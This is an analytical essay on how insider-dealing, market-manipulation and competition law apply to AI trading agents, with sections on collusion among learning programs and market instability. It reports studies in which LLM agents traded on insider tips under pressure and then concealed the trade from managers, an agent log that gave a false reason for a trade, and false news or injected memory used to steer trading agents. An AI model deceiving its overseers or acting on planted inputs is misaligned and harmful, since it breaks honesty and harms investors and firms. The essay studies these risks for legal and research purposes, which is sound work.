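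Information also does not become public just because anyone could find it. In *Brännelius*, two shareholders in the bus company Hybricon sold shares after learning that it had lost a municipal contract, about 40 minutes before Hybricon announced the loss. Under Swedish law anyone could have asked to see the decision, but the Court held that information becomes public only when the issuer publishes it in the prescribed way. Giltjes and Pijls, two Dutch specialists in financial law, argue in *When Is Information Public Under the European Market Abuse Regulation?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the Court can only have meant this rule for the facts of that case. Otherwise, investors who watched a company's main factory burn down could not trade until the company confirmed the fire.

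Their reading is more workable, but the Court's wording is against it. That wording is a problem for firms whose models collect tender results, court filings and satellite images. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), the Market Abuse Regulation, states that research based on publicly available data is not in itself inside information, but a tender result on a council's website might not count as publicly available if *Brännelius* is read literally.

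American law bases liability for insider trading on a breach of duty rather than on unequal access to information. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (Wilson, MacKay and colleagues, 2026) summarises its two main theories. Under the classical theory, liability depends on the trader's relationship with the company whose shares he trades, as when a director of a company buys its shares before a takeover. The misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), covers an outsider who trades on information from a source to whom he owed a duty of trust and confidence. Someone who overhears a merger plan on a train and owes nobody a duty can usually trade on it in the United States, but not in the EU if he ought to realise that it is inside information.

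Under a newer American theory, "shadow trading", using inside information about one company to trade in another can be insider trading. This matters for models that learn links between companies. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer would probably buy his employer, and seven minutes later he bought options on another company, Incyte. He made about $107,000. A jury found him liable in 2024, and his appeal was still pending in August 2026. EU law may reach such trades more easily, since the information need only relate "indirectly" to the company whose securities are traded.

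A firm that receives a tip about Medivation can block its trading agent from buying Medivation, but it would also need to know which other shares to block. Wilson and colleagues had an LLM use annual reports to score how similar other companies were to the targets of 30 acquisitions. Across 217 companies, the scores were almost unrelated to how the shares moved on the day the acquisition was announced (rank correlation of 0.07). The LLM did rank Incyte third among Medivation's peers. A trading model that learns from prices might find profitable links that a filter based on company reports would miss.

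### Possession and use

Article 8 of the regulation defines insider dealing as possessing inside information and using it to buy or sell, or to cancel or change an earlier order. Use is hard to prove because it happens in the trader's mind. *The Use of Inside Information* explains that the Court of Justice therefore held in *Spector Photo Group* (2009) that trading while possessing inside information is enough to presume use, without proof of intent. The defendant can rebut the presumption. The court developed it under an earlier directive, but the present regulation repeats it in a recital.

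In the United States, the test under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1 is whether the trader was aware of the inside information when he traded. The SEC doesn't have to prove that the information caused the trade, but it must still prove a breach of duty and scienter.

Both systems protect large firms that keep inside information from their traders. Under Article 9 (*Legitimate behaviour*) of the EU and UK rules, a company that possesses inside information is not treated as having used it if effective internal barriers kept it from the "natural person" who made the decision to trade and from any other who may have influenced that decision. The American defence similarly refers to the individual who made the investment decision. If a trading agent reads a secret email and buys shares before any employee has seen it, no natural person with the information made the decision, so the firm could claim to meet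 the condition. A court would probably reject this claim, because the provision exists to reward barriers and this firm had none. But the text does not specify what a barrier around a model has to do.

### Three cases

A fund gives its LLM agent access to a shared mailbox. An adviser's email about an unannounced takeover arrives at 10:02, and the agent's software adds it to the prompt. The agent buys 20,000 shares in the target company at 10:05. In its log, it records strong sales as the reason and does not mention the email. Nobody at the fund can tell whether the email affected the decision.

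Under EU law, the fund almost certainly possessed the information, because the email was on its own system, and the presumption of use applies. The log is poor evidence against that presumption, because an explanation written after a trade can be a rationalisation. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two models to choose secretly from ten options. When he let random sampling pick an option and added it to the conversation, the models' later explanations fitted whatever had been picked.

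The fund could instead rerun the agent. Suppose that it buys in 90 of 100 runs with the email and in 60 of 100 runs without it. If the email never discourages a purchase, the share of purchases that happened only because of it is

(90 − 60) / 90 = 1/3

If the fund then argues that the agent would probably have bought anyway, that should not be enough, because a trader who would have bought anyway may still have relied on the tip, and the fund's agent buys 50% more often when it has one. The fund would have a much better rebuttal if the agent bought equally often, and in similar amounts, in runs with and without the tip. In the United States, the fund may not need a rebuttal because no employee knew about the email, unless someone was reckless in connecting the mailbox.

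**A message from another agent.** A bank's trading agent is selling a client's shares in small lots throughout the day and asks a compliance agent about the company. If the compliance agent replies only that the company is on a restricted list, *Carnegie* suggests that the message is neutral. If the reply adds that the chief executive is barred from selling, it probably contains inside information, even though neither agent knows what has happened. A filter that removes deal documents but lets such notices through would not be enough.

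Continuing the sale may be lawful, since Article 9 of the European Union's regulation protects trades that fulfil an obligation arising from an earlier order. Selling faster would be much harder to defend, because a change to an existing order after the information arrives is presumed to be insider dealing under the regulation.

A software company fine-tunes a model on its clients' documents, which include a law firm's confidential draft of a merger agreement. A hedge fund that has never seen the draft uses the model in its trading agent, and the agent keeps buying shares in the merger's target.

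Models can trade on information they absorbed in training. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) reports that this was the only edge LLM agents had when trading around earnings announcements and bad news. Memorised history is lawful to use because it is public, and most secrets also become public before a new model is released. The risk of trading on inside information is greater when a vendor retrains often or lets the model search recent client files.

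It is unsettled whether the fund "possesses" a fact that exists only as a slight change in millions of numerical weights. The case for possession is stronger if the model outputs the buyer's name when prompted. Even then, the fund would probably be liable only if it ought to have known that this was inside information. A contract allowing the vendor to train on client files, or an unlikely run of purchases just before takeovers, might establish that. Under American law, liability would also depend on whether the fund knew or should have known of a breach of duty. The vendor is more exposed to liability in both legal systems, because it received the draft in confidence and passed on its contents.

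### The Apollo Research experiment

In November 2023 Apollo Research, an AI safety company, demonstrated that an LLM agent could knowingly trade on an insider tip. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes the set-up. GPT-4 played Alpha, an investment manager at WhiteStone, a fictional firm that had performed badly for several quarters. A message told Alpha about a surprise merger and warned that management would not approve of trading on it. Alpha at first declined, but bought the shares after further messages said that the announcement was hours away, that a downturn might ruin the firm and that everyone was counting on Alpha.

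The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* reports that the behaviour recurred consistently in repeated tests. In a critique of the experiment, Shkolnikov notes that how often Alpha traded depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from permissive to strongly discouraging. He argues that the researchers supplied the role and the pressure, so the result does not show that the model had formed a criminal aim of its own. That is a fair objection to claims about the model's character, but it matters less for market abuse. A real trading agent also gets its role and targets from someone else, and the firm would have to explain the trade either way.

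In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario on seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They varied the instructions in four ways and the pressure in five, and ran each combination 100 times per model. Some runs used a single agent. In others, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and a third decided.

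| Share of runs that traded on the tip | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Existential pressure | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| All conditions, after honesty training | 24% | 37% |

In both experiments, agents that had traded on the tip tended to conceal it when they reported to their manager.

The increase for teams may be partly due to the agents' job descriptions. No prompt told the agents to trade on the tip, but the first agent's role was to pass on relevant public and private signals, so the tip reached its colleagues in the normal workflow. The danger is still realistic, because a firm could easily give a research agent the same instruction. The improvement from honesty training is encouraging because the training used general examples that did not involve insider trading, but more than a third of team runs still ended in the trade. Trading also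 remained common under existential pressure when the instructions stressed compliance, so a firm that relied on a sentence in the prompt to prevent insider dealing would be poorly protected.

These rates do not carry over to the best current systems. Onyame and colleagues tested only open models from 2024 and early 2025. Shkolnikov used newer ones, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, but his runs started after the trade and measured only what the models reported about it.

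### Planting false news for models to read

Secrecy is not the only problem with a model's inputs. Someone can also profit by feeding false information to other people's models:

1. The planter buys 20,000 shares at about £10.00.
2. He posts a forged notice on a forum, stating that a rival will bid £13 a share, and repeats it from several other accounts.
3. A data vendor's program copies the posts and sends them to trading firms.
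4. At each firm, an LLM turns the text into a sentiment score. The score raises a price forecast from £10.01 to £10.60, and a fixed rule buys.
5. The planter sells his shares to these firms at an average of £10.30, making £6,000.
6. The company denies the story and the price returns to £10.00. A firm that bought 5,000 shares at £10.30 has lost £1,500.

People have spread false rumours about shares for centuries, but here the text only has to change a classifier's output, and the orders may go out before anyone reads it. Byrd's simulated agent learned to write social media posts that worked the same way.

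The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) warned about this in April 2026. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) separates attacks on live inputs, like the one above, from attacks on training data, in which someone plants false records or changes the labels a model learns from. It also cites research on crypto-trading agents that store past messages as memory. An attacker who inserts an instruction into that memory can influence the agent long after the original message, and may cause it to transfer funds without authorisation.

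The AFM has better evidence that the online sources AI models use are vulnerable than that this has caused harm. It cites an analysis of 680 million AI citations, in which Reddit supplied more than 6% of those from the search service Perplexity. As a market example, it describes a post on X in April 2025 that falsely reported a 90-day pause in US tariffs, from an account with just over 1,100 followers. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, before the White House denied the story. But people could read the post too, and the AFM does not show how much of the buying came from models or that anyone planted the story for profit. The risk that many models may react together to one false item is a matter of market stability.

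### The planter and the firm that believed him

The man who planted the false notice in the example is an easy case for regulators. He knew the notice was false, which satisfies both the mental element for spreading false information under Article 12 and the American scienter requirement. The EU regulation treats social media and anonymous blogs like any other channel.

Poisoned training data fits the law less well. Changing the labels in a data set is not obviously "spreading" information when no person will read them, and the effect may come months later through another firm's orders. The AFM points to the words "any other behaviour" in Article 12, which could cover this, but suggests they may need reinterpretation. A court could reasonably find a signal misleading even if only a machine receives it, since the machine's orders then move the price for everyone.

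The deceived firm's position is less clear. The AFM holds that firms remain fully accountable for the outcomes of their systems, and cites the RTS 6 rule that trading algorithms must not behave in an unintended manner. But a program that buys on good news does what its designers intended. Its orders are also hard to call manipulation, because the firm really wanted the shares. Neither rule specifies how carefully a firm must check a report before its model trades on it.

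No definite test covers the purchase. But if the firm repeats the story, for instance because its LLM includes the forged bid in a market summary for clients, the summary would fall under the same test as the posts by Byrd's agent.

Requiring the issuer's confirmation before every trade would prevent most of these losses, but it would also remove most of the reason for reading news quickly. A more practical duty would depend on the source and the size of the order. A firm might let its model trade freely on an exchange announcement but require a second, independent source before a large purchase based on an unknown account. This would not stop someone who controls both sources from planting false information.

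Under EU law, a court deciding whether a message was credible enough to be inside information must give particular weight to its source, as Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains in a comment on *Carnegie*. If the forged bid arrives as a confidential email, apparently from an adviser, and the firm's agent buys, the firm loses money and may also face an insider-dealing case, because information does not have to be correct to be inside information. The error in *Carnegie* was a matter of minutes, and a court might treat a complete invention differently. However, Article 14 also prohibits attempted insider dealing, so a convincing forgery could make the firm's belief in the email easier to excuse but its trade harder to excuse.

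## Collusion between trading systems without an agreement

Economists say traders collude when they earn more than competition would allow and keep doing so because each would lose by starting to compete. Competition lawyers look for an agreement between the traders. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) bans agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", a looser kind of cooperation that still requires some contact between them. The UK has a nearly identical rule to the European one.

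The legal and economic definitions of collusion do not always cover the same cases. Two dealers who agree to widen their spreads have broken the law, even if they undercut each other the same day and gain nothing. Two trading programs that learn to compete less aggressively with each other could earn extra profit for years although their owners have never met, which economists call algorithmic collusion.

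### When restraint pays

Suppose two trading firms meet in the same market every day. If both compete hard on a given day, each earns N = 8. If both hold back, each earns C = 10. If only one holds back, the other earns D = 14. Both firms follow a trigger strategy, which means they hold back until either one competes hard, then compete hard every day after that.

Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a firm gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. The two options are then worth:

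Holding back: C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

Breaking ranks: D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N) = (14 − 10) / (14 − 8) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

For a firm with δ = 0.95, holding back is worth 200 and breaking ranks is worth 166, so it holds back. With δ = 0.5, holding back is worth 20 and breaking ranks is worth 22, so it breaks ranks. Neither firm has to talk to the other to decide to hold back.

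The minimum discount factor, δ, that sustains collusion depends on how long punishment lasts. If punishment lasts three days, δ must be at least about 0.81, and if it lasts two, no δ below 1 is enough. The firms must also be able to detect aggressive trading. In most markets a trader sees the price but not who moved it, and it may have been a pension fund that needed shares. Green and Porter showed in 1984 that collusion can still survive if every firm punishes whenever the price moves past a set limit, whoever moved it. Some punishments then follow price moves that did not result from cheating.

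Regulators have generally assumed that people can't sustain collusion without communicating. According to Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's Sintra forum, this is why they look for evidence of communication or even intent. He doubts that the assumption holds for programs that learn from stored experience.

### A simulated market with informed traders

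The doubt rests on an experiment. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market on a well-known model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each round, participants trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. There are four kinds of participant:

- Speculators know what the asset will pay (*v*), for instance from their own research, and choose an order *x*.
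- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts, for reasons unrelated to value. The standard deviation of their orders is σ.
- "Information-insensitive" investors buy more when the price *p* is below its usual level and sell when it is above. Their demand is −ξ(*p* − average value), so a large ξ means that there are many of them. Pension funds that hedge and retail investors who trade on chart patterns are the intended examples.
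- A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent what, and sets one price. It tries to avoid both a large inventory and a price far from the true value.

A speculator who buys *x* shares worth *v* each at price *p* earns (*v* − *p*)*x*, and its own buying raises *p*. Rivals who know the same thing therefore reduce each other's profits by buying. In a simple example, two funds' research shows that a share trading at £10.00 is worth £10.90. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 1 penny, and both funds pay the final price.

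| | Shares each fund buys | Final price | Gap to true value | Profit per fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 30,000 | £10.60 | 30p | £9,000 |
| Partial restraint | 26,250 | £10.525 | 37.5p | £9,844 |
| Perfect cartel | 22,500 | £10.45 | 45p | £10,125 |

Partial restraint gives each fund three-quarters of the extra profit it would make in a perfect cartel. Each fund's profit is only 9% higher than under competition, but the pricing error is 25% larger and sellers receive 7.5 pence a share less. A fund that deviated from the perfect cartel would buy 33,750 shares and make about £11,391, so by the formula above a discount factor of 0.53 is enough to sustain the cartel.

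Dou and colleagues measure collusion on the same scale:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel.

They then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, a basic form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. After each round it updates one entry:

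new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

α sets how quickly old results lose influence on the program's choices. In the main experiments α was 0.01 and δ was 0.95. The programs chose among 15 order sizes, and their only inputs were the current value and the previous round's value and price. They mostly acted at random at first, and later mostly took the action with the best score. In each run, two programs that could not communicate traded until neither had changed its strategy for a million rounds. This took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds across all the experiments. Each setting had 1,000 separate runs.

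### Collusion by price trigger

With little noise (σ = 0.1) and many information-insensitive investors (ξ = 500), Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The programs had learned a scheme very close to Green and Porter's.

The evidence for this is good because Dou and colleagues experimented on the trained programs. They first disturbed the price with an unexpected noise order. On average, the programs did not react to an order 0.25% the size of a speculator's usual order. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each set off a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next round and a weaker one in the round after. This pattern is consistent with a fixed threshold, but not with a response proportional to the disturbance. They also forced one program to trade aggressively for a single round. That program gained and its rival lost, and in the next round both traded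 aggressively and lost.

Finally, they retrained the programs without access to the previous price, and Δ fell to zero. The programs had been using that price to monitor each other, even though their design included no information that a rival existed.

The learning process explains how this is possible. Large orders score well while everyone acts at random, so both programs trade aggressively when the random phase fades. This moves the price a long way and earns both of them little. Each table now records that rounds after an extreme price earn little. Trading aggressively after a moderate price leads to those rounds, so its score falls until a small order scores higher. Both programs then switch to small orders and earn more, which keeps the score of small orders high. Aggressive trading still has the highest score after an extreme price, and this acts as the punishment.

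### Collusion by shared learning bias

When noise was heavy (σ = 100) or there were few information-insensitive investors (ξ = 5), the price revealed too little about any program's behaviour to trigger a punishment. The programs still earned more than they would have under competition, because all of them had learned to trade too cautiously.

A large buy order loses a lot of money if noise traders buy in the same round and drive up the price. The program then lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it gets no new results that could correct the estimate. If the noise goes the other way, the program overestimates the profit from large orders and keeps placing them until later results correct the error. Only the underestimates persist, and they mostly affect large orders, because noise changes the profits of those orders the most. Dou and colleagues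 call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

When they forced a program to trade aggressively in the noisy market, it gained at its rival's expense, and the next round both went back to what they had been doing. Nobody was punished. Their other experiments also separate the two mechanisms:

| | Price trigger | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
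| More noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Higher discount factor | More collusion | Almost no effect |
| More speculators (from 2 to 9) | Less collusion, from four upwards | More collusion |
| Faster forgetting (higher α) | No simple pattern | More collusion |

As a result, Δ is high when noise is very low or very high, and lower in between. Under learning bias, adding more speculators has the opposite effect to the one the study's own theory predicts.

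Both kinds of collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid than competition would have. In the low-noise market, the two speculators earned about 54 units each, while the information-insensitive investors lost about 108 and everyone else roughly broke even. Most of that loss is not due to collusion, because if profits were 10% above the competitive level, competing speculators would still have earned about 98. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with Dou and Goldstein, Goldstein says that noise traders become the main source of collusive profit when the market is very noisy. This is true at σ = 250, where noise traders lost about 125 and the information-insensitive investors made a small gain, but not at σ = 100, where noise traders lost only 20 and the information-insensitive investors lost 88.

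### Programs that plan

The programs in that study react only to past events. In a sequel, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the learning programs an explicit planning module so they could predict how an order today would change the market later. They also added positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

Suppose good news raises a share's true value from £10.00 to £10.50. In the pattern Goldstein describes, the programs buy together and push the price above £10.50, perhaps to £10.80. The positive-feedback investors follow, and the programs sell to them before the price falls back. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent also bought first and sold afterwards, but it acted alone, whereas this pattern requires several programs to buy and sell together.

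Coordinating during a bubble is harder for speculators than holding back. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles. Once the bubble is large, each speculator would gain by selling before the others, which undermines the plan. And if one defects early and no large bubble forms, there is little profit to take away from the defector as punishment. When feedback trading was strong, the programs nevertheless overcame both obstacles without communicating, using what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules.

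Such a bubble does not by itself prove collusion. The economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed decades ago that rational speculators may amplify the swings of positive-feedback traders. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives the effect mathematically for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that quotes prices by formula. A speculator that would ride the trend whatever its rivals did has no need to collude. The sequel's result may still count as collusion because, according to Goldstein, the programs' price path differed from the one speculators would produce without coordinating. He presents the research as work in progress.

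### Is it collusion, and would it happen in a real market?

The best-known criticism of the first study concerns its use of the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) counted 322 variants of the word in 44 pages. He wrote that to collude is to have a secret agreement, yet according to the abstract, there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". He questioned how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent.

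This is a fair point about legal language, and the researchers partly concede it, since they define collusion by behaviour and note that legal definitions usually stress intent. The economic claim in Brown's title is harder to defend. The competitive benchmark already includes the caution that informed traders show in any market to avoid giving away what they know. In the share example, the two competing funds stop at 60,000 shares between them, although bringing the price to its true value would take 90,000. Δ measures only restraint beyond that point. Ordinary caution also doesn't explain why the extra profit disappeared when the programs could no longer see the last price.

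Brown's objection is much stronger against the learning bias. Dou and colleagues count an outcome as collusive if the traders earn more than competitors would and if each could gain in the short term by deviating, at a cost to the others. The definition doesn't require punishment, so a market full of nervous human fund managers would also meet it, though few people would accuse them of collusion. It seems better to describe the noisy market as one with weak competition between poor learners. Investors lose in much the same way as they would from collusion, but the remedy may be different.

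Poor learners also seem unlikely to survive. Dou and colleagues tried pairs of programs with different values of α in the noisy market. When both forgot quickly (α = 0.1), each had a Δ of 0.8. When both forgot slowly (α = 0.001), which makes learning more accurate, each had 0.2. But when a slow forgetter met a fast one, the slow one reached 1.2, more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit, and the fast one had 0.1. So each firm has a strong reason to build a better learner, and if both do, most of the extra profit disappears. The researchers reply that programs allowed to choose their own α settled on high values together, a sort of collusion to learn poorly. But real firms have engineers who compare their models with the state of the art and are paid to beat it.

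Yang raised practical objections to the price-trigger result in discussion slides also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asking whether anyone trains for so long, whether there are enough observations, and whether market conditions stay the same in the meantime. Training in a live market would take too long. If a round is a trading day, as it would be for options that expire daily, 20 million rounds would last about 79,000 years. Even at one round a second, the fastest runs would need more than three years of trading hours. A firm would therefore have to train its program in a simulator. Its rivals would train theirs in separate simulators, so the programs would not have learned to punish each other.

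Goldstein answers doubts about realism by saying that AI agents, unlike human subjects, "do not know the difference" between the laboratory and the field. This shows only that a program would behave the same way in the same environment. It matters more whether the two environments match, and the training times suggest that they don't match very well.

The researchers have a better answer to the complaint that Q-learners are too simple, which is that price-trigger collusion grew stronger when the programs could observe more, such as a longer history of prices or past order flows. The results also held when the market maker was a Q-learner. Other work suggests that sophistication is not required. Yang lists a study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which Q-learning market makers failed to undercut each other, and Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025)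 covers findings that even simple pricing algorithms can make goods more expensive. Neither replicates the trading result. Yang's own work points to a benefit of cautious learning. In his simulations of currency attacks, Q-learning speculators attacked less often and so avoided triggering crises.

Price-trigger collusion depends on a small number of traders. It weakened with four or more speculators, and no outsider with the same information could enter and trade freely. Such collusion is most plausible where very few firms can value something quickly, as with some expiring options.

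There is little evidence from real markets either way. Goldstein explains that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues quote Gary Gensler's remark, made as chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but this remark is not a measurement. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively. At present, the price trigger is a well-understood possibility in a simplified market, but there is no good estimate of how common it is in real markets.

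### Why competition law probably misses it

Suppose the two funds in the share example each run a learning program that has settled on 26,250 shares, and the funds have never been in contact. American courts have held since *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour is not itself an agreement, even if each firm knows what the other is doing. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) makes it hard to begin a case without facts that suggest an actual agreement. European law reaches only slightly further. In *Suiker Unie* (1975) the Court of Justice said firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' behaviour, so long as there is no direct or indirect contact meant to influence it. The researchers seem to accept this. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quotes their warning that AI traders can collude "even without explicit coordination that violates antitrust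 regulations".

A case involving human dealers shows how much proving collusion depends on evidence of contact. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in 1996 and settled with them. The price pattern had raised suspicion, but the government also had recorded telephone calls in which traders pressed each other to respect the convention. If two Q-learners enforced the same convention, the prices would be the only evidence.

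A firm's knowledge of what its trading program is doing makes little difference under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. Suppose an engineer at one fund discovers that its program punishes a rival's aggressive trading, and leaves it running because profits are good. In a manipulation case, her knowledge could establish the missing intent. It does not establish an agreement under section 1, because the fund is still following a profitable strategy on its own. If she calls the rival's engineer and they both decide to leave their programs unchanged, they have made an agreement, and the firms are in serious legal trouble.

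The outcome is less certain if both funds license their model from the same vendor. Competition lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when rivals coordinate through a common supplier, and Dou and colleagues suggest that shared foundation models could create something similar, "whether deliberate or incidental". The law treats deliberate and incidental coordination very differently. In *Eturas* (2016), travel agents could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice if they knew that their booking platform had announced a cap on discounts and did not object. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), an American appeals court held that hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not by themselves restrain trade. Funds that merely license the same model are closer to the hotels, though they would be closer to the travel agents if the vendor told its customers that the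 model trades less aggressively when other customers do.

LLM agents can write to each other. If two firms' agents exchanged messages about how much they planned to buy, a court could well treat this as contact between the firms, even if no employee read the messages.

Other parts of competition law don't require an agreement, but they have their own limits. Article 102 TFEU covers abuse by several firms that are dominant together. In the merger case *Airtours* (2002), a European court held that tacit coordination requires firms to be able to monitor each other and deter deviation, and outsiders to be unable to disrupt the arrangement. The trigger strategy has much the same conditions. But two funds will rarely dominate a liquid market, and a regulator would have to show that buying too few shares is an abuse. In the United States, an appeals court refused in 1984 to let the Federal Trade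 Commission use its power over "unfair methods of competition" against parallel pricing that involved no agreement and no bad purpose. American plaintiffs might fail even with proof of an agreement. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court held that securities regulation displaced an antitrust claim about share offerings, and defendants would surely argue the same about trading that the SEC supervises.

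### Whether market-abuse law reaches it

Holding back also fits poorly under market-abuse law. Each fund really wants the 26,250 shares it orders, so the orders give no false signal. No rule obliges a fund to trade on its research until the profit is competed away, even though the resulting price, 7.5 pence lower than under competition, could be called artificial. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation does prohibit "persons acting in collaboration" from securing a dominant position that fixes prices, but collaboration again requires an agreement, which is missing here. A claim under American manipulation law would usually fail at an earlier step, for lack of intent or recklessness.

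The planning programs are more exposed to a manipulation case. They buy a share past its true value and then sell, and the EU's list of indicators for manipulation includes concentrated trading that causes a price change which later reverses. Under a test based on effects, a regulator in Paris or London would have a respectable case without proving any agreement. But a fund that buys on good news and sells at a profit a week later leaves a similar record. And if five firms' programs each contributed a fifth of the rise, each firm can say that its own orders hardly moved the price.

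### Remedies

Goldstein thinks regulators may have to change their approach to collusion, and more urgently to manipulation by planning programs, but he doesn't propose a rule. In the Wharton interview he names factors that regulators could influence, including the concentration of AI technology, control over data and the similarity of algorithms. The experiments only partly support targeting these factors. Similar algorithms made collusion easier, but pairs with different values of α still colluded substantially, so requiring firms to use different vendors might not achieve much. Widening access to data looks more useful, at least against price triggers, because more firms could then become informed speculators.

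Price-trigger collusion depends on seeing the last price, so an exchange could disrupt it by publishing prices late or less precisely. But every honest trader would lose the same information, and the experiments suggest that with enough noise in prices, collusion would come from learning bias instead of the threat of punishment. Research on online shopping suggests that a platform can protect buyers by treating sellers according to their past behaviour, but a stock exchange is much less able to do this because it is supposed to treat its members alike.

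A more direct approach is to change the legal definition of collusion. Dou and colleagues cite a 2018 article by the economist Joseph Harrington, which considers whether the law should define collusion as high prices maintained by a scheme of reward and punishment, with or without an agreement. This would bring the legal definition close to the one economists use, and the experiments show how an authority might apply it. The authority could run both funds' programs in one simulator, force one to trade aggressively for a round, and see whether the other responds in a way that costs it money now and makes sense only as a deterrent. It could also hide the last price from the programs and check whether the extra profit disappears.

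Such a test would clear programs that are merely cautious, which seems right, although it would not help the investors who lose to them. It would be harder to run than the similar simulator test for spoofing, because it needs the models of both rivals and so no firm can run it alone. If the rivals gave each other their models, they would create the contact that Article 101 prohibits, so only a regulator or another neutral party could hold both.

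## Whether AI trading makes markets less stable

Trading programs could cause a crash without coordinating, and a crash can do much more harm than collusion, which takes a little money from many investors. A market is unstable when prices move much further than the news justifies, or when people who need to trade can't find anyone to trade with at a reasonable price. Both can happen even when every program does what its owner intended and nobody breaks a rule on market abuse.

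Researchers disagree about whether AI makes this more likely, partly because many of them use the word "herding" for several different things.

### Four mechanisms

Suppose a share trades at £10.00, the company announces a change of auditor, and several funds' AI systems sell. The price could fall a long way for at least four reasons.

Herding means that traders copy others instead of acting on their own information. For example, a fund's model might classify an announcement as harmless but sell anyway because it treats the falling price as a sign that other traders have information it lacks.

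In a monoculture, many firms rely on the same or similar models, data or providers, so their errors and reactions coincide. For example, if five funds license the same LLM and it misclassifies a routine change of auditor as a sign of fraud, all five would sell the company's shares, even if none could see the others' trades.

Risk limits can turn a fall in the price into further sales. Many funds hold less of an asset when its volatility (the size of its recent price swings) rises. A fund with a volatility target of 12% that sees volatility go from 12% to 16% keeps 12/16, or 75%, of its holding and sells the rest. Those sales lower the price and raise volatility again, so other funds reach their limits. If every 1% fall causes sales that lower the price by another *m* per cent, an initial fall of 1% grows to

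1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

per cent. The total is 2% when *m* is 0.5 and 5% when *m* is 0.8. When *m* is 1 or more the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until buyers without such a rule step in.

Market makers can also withdraw liquidity by cancelling their orders. An order of the same size then moves the price further, as in the earlier example of the pension fund.

In a real crash these mechanisms would probably trigger each other, but they need different remedies. Having five funds use different LLMs would help if the trouble began with one model's misreading, but not if it began because the funds shared a volatility target.

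### How similar orders add up

Take 100 traders whose orders over some short period average zero, with a variance of σ² each. If the average correlation between two traders' orders is ρ, the variance of the total is

Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

because the total contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². For N = 100 and σ = 1:

| Correlation (ρ) | Variance of total | Standard deviation | Number of independent traders with the same average |
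|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 14 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 33 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 3,070 | 55 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

If one unit is 1,000 shares and moves the price by a penny, a correlation of 0.3 raises the typical price move from 10 pence to 55 pence. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in any two traders' records, doubles the variance. The last column shows how variable the traders' average order is. At a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 traders varies as much as the average of about three independent ones. Adding more traders hardly reduces this variability, because the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is 0.55 here.

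However, the formula measures only how large the combined order is likely to be. If all 100 traders buy because the share is worth more, the price reaches its proper level sooner. Correlation makes a market less stable when the traders share a mistake, or when they all have to sell for reasons unrelated to value.

### Herding and runs

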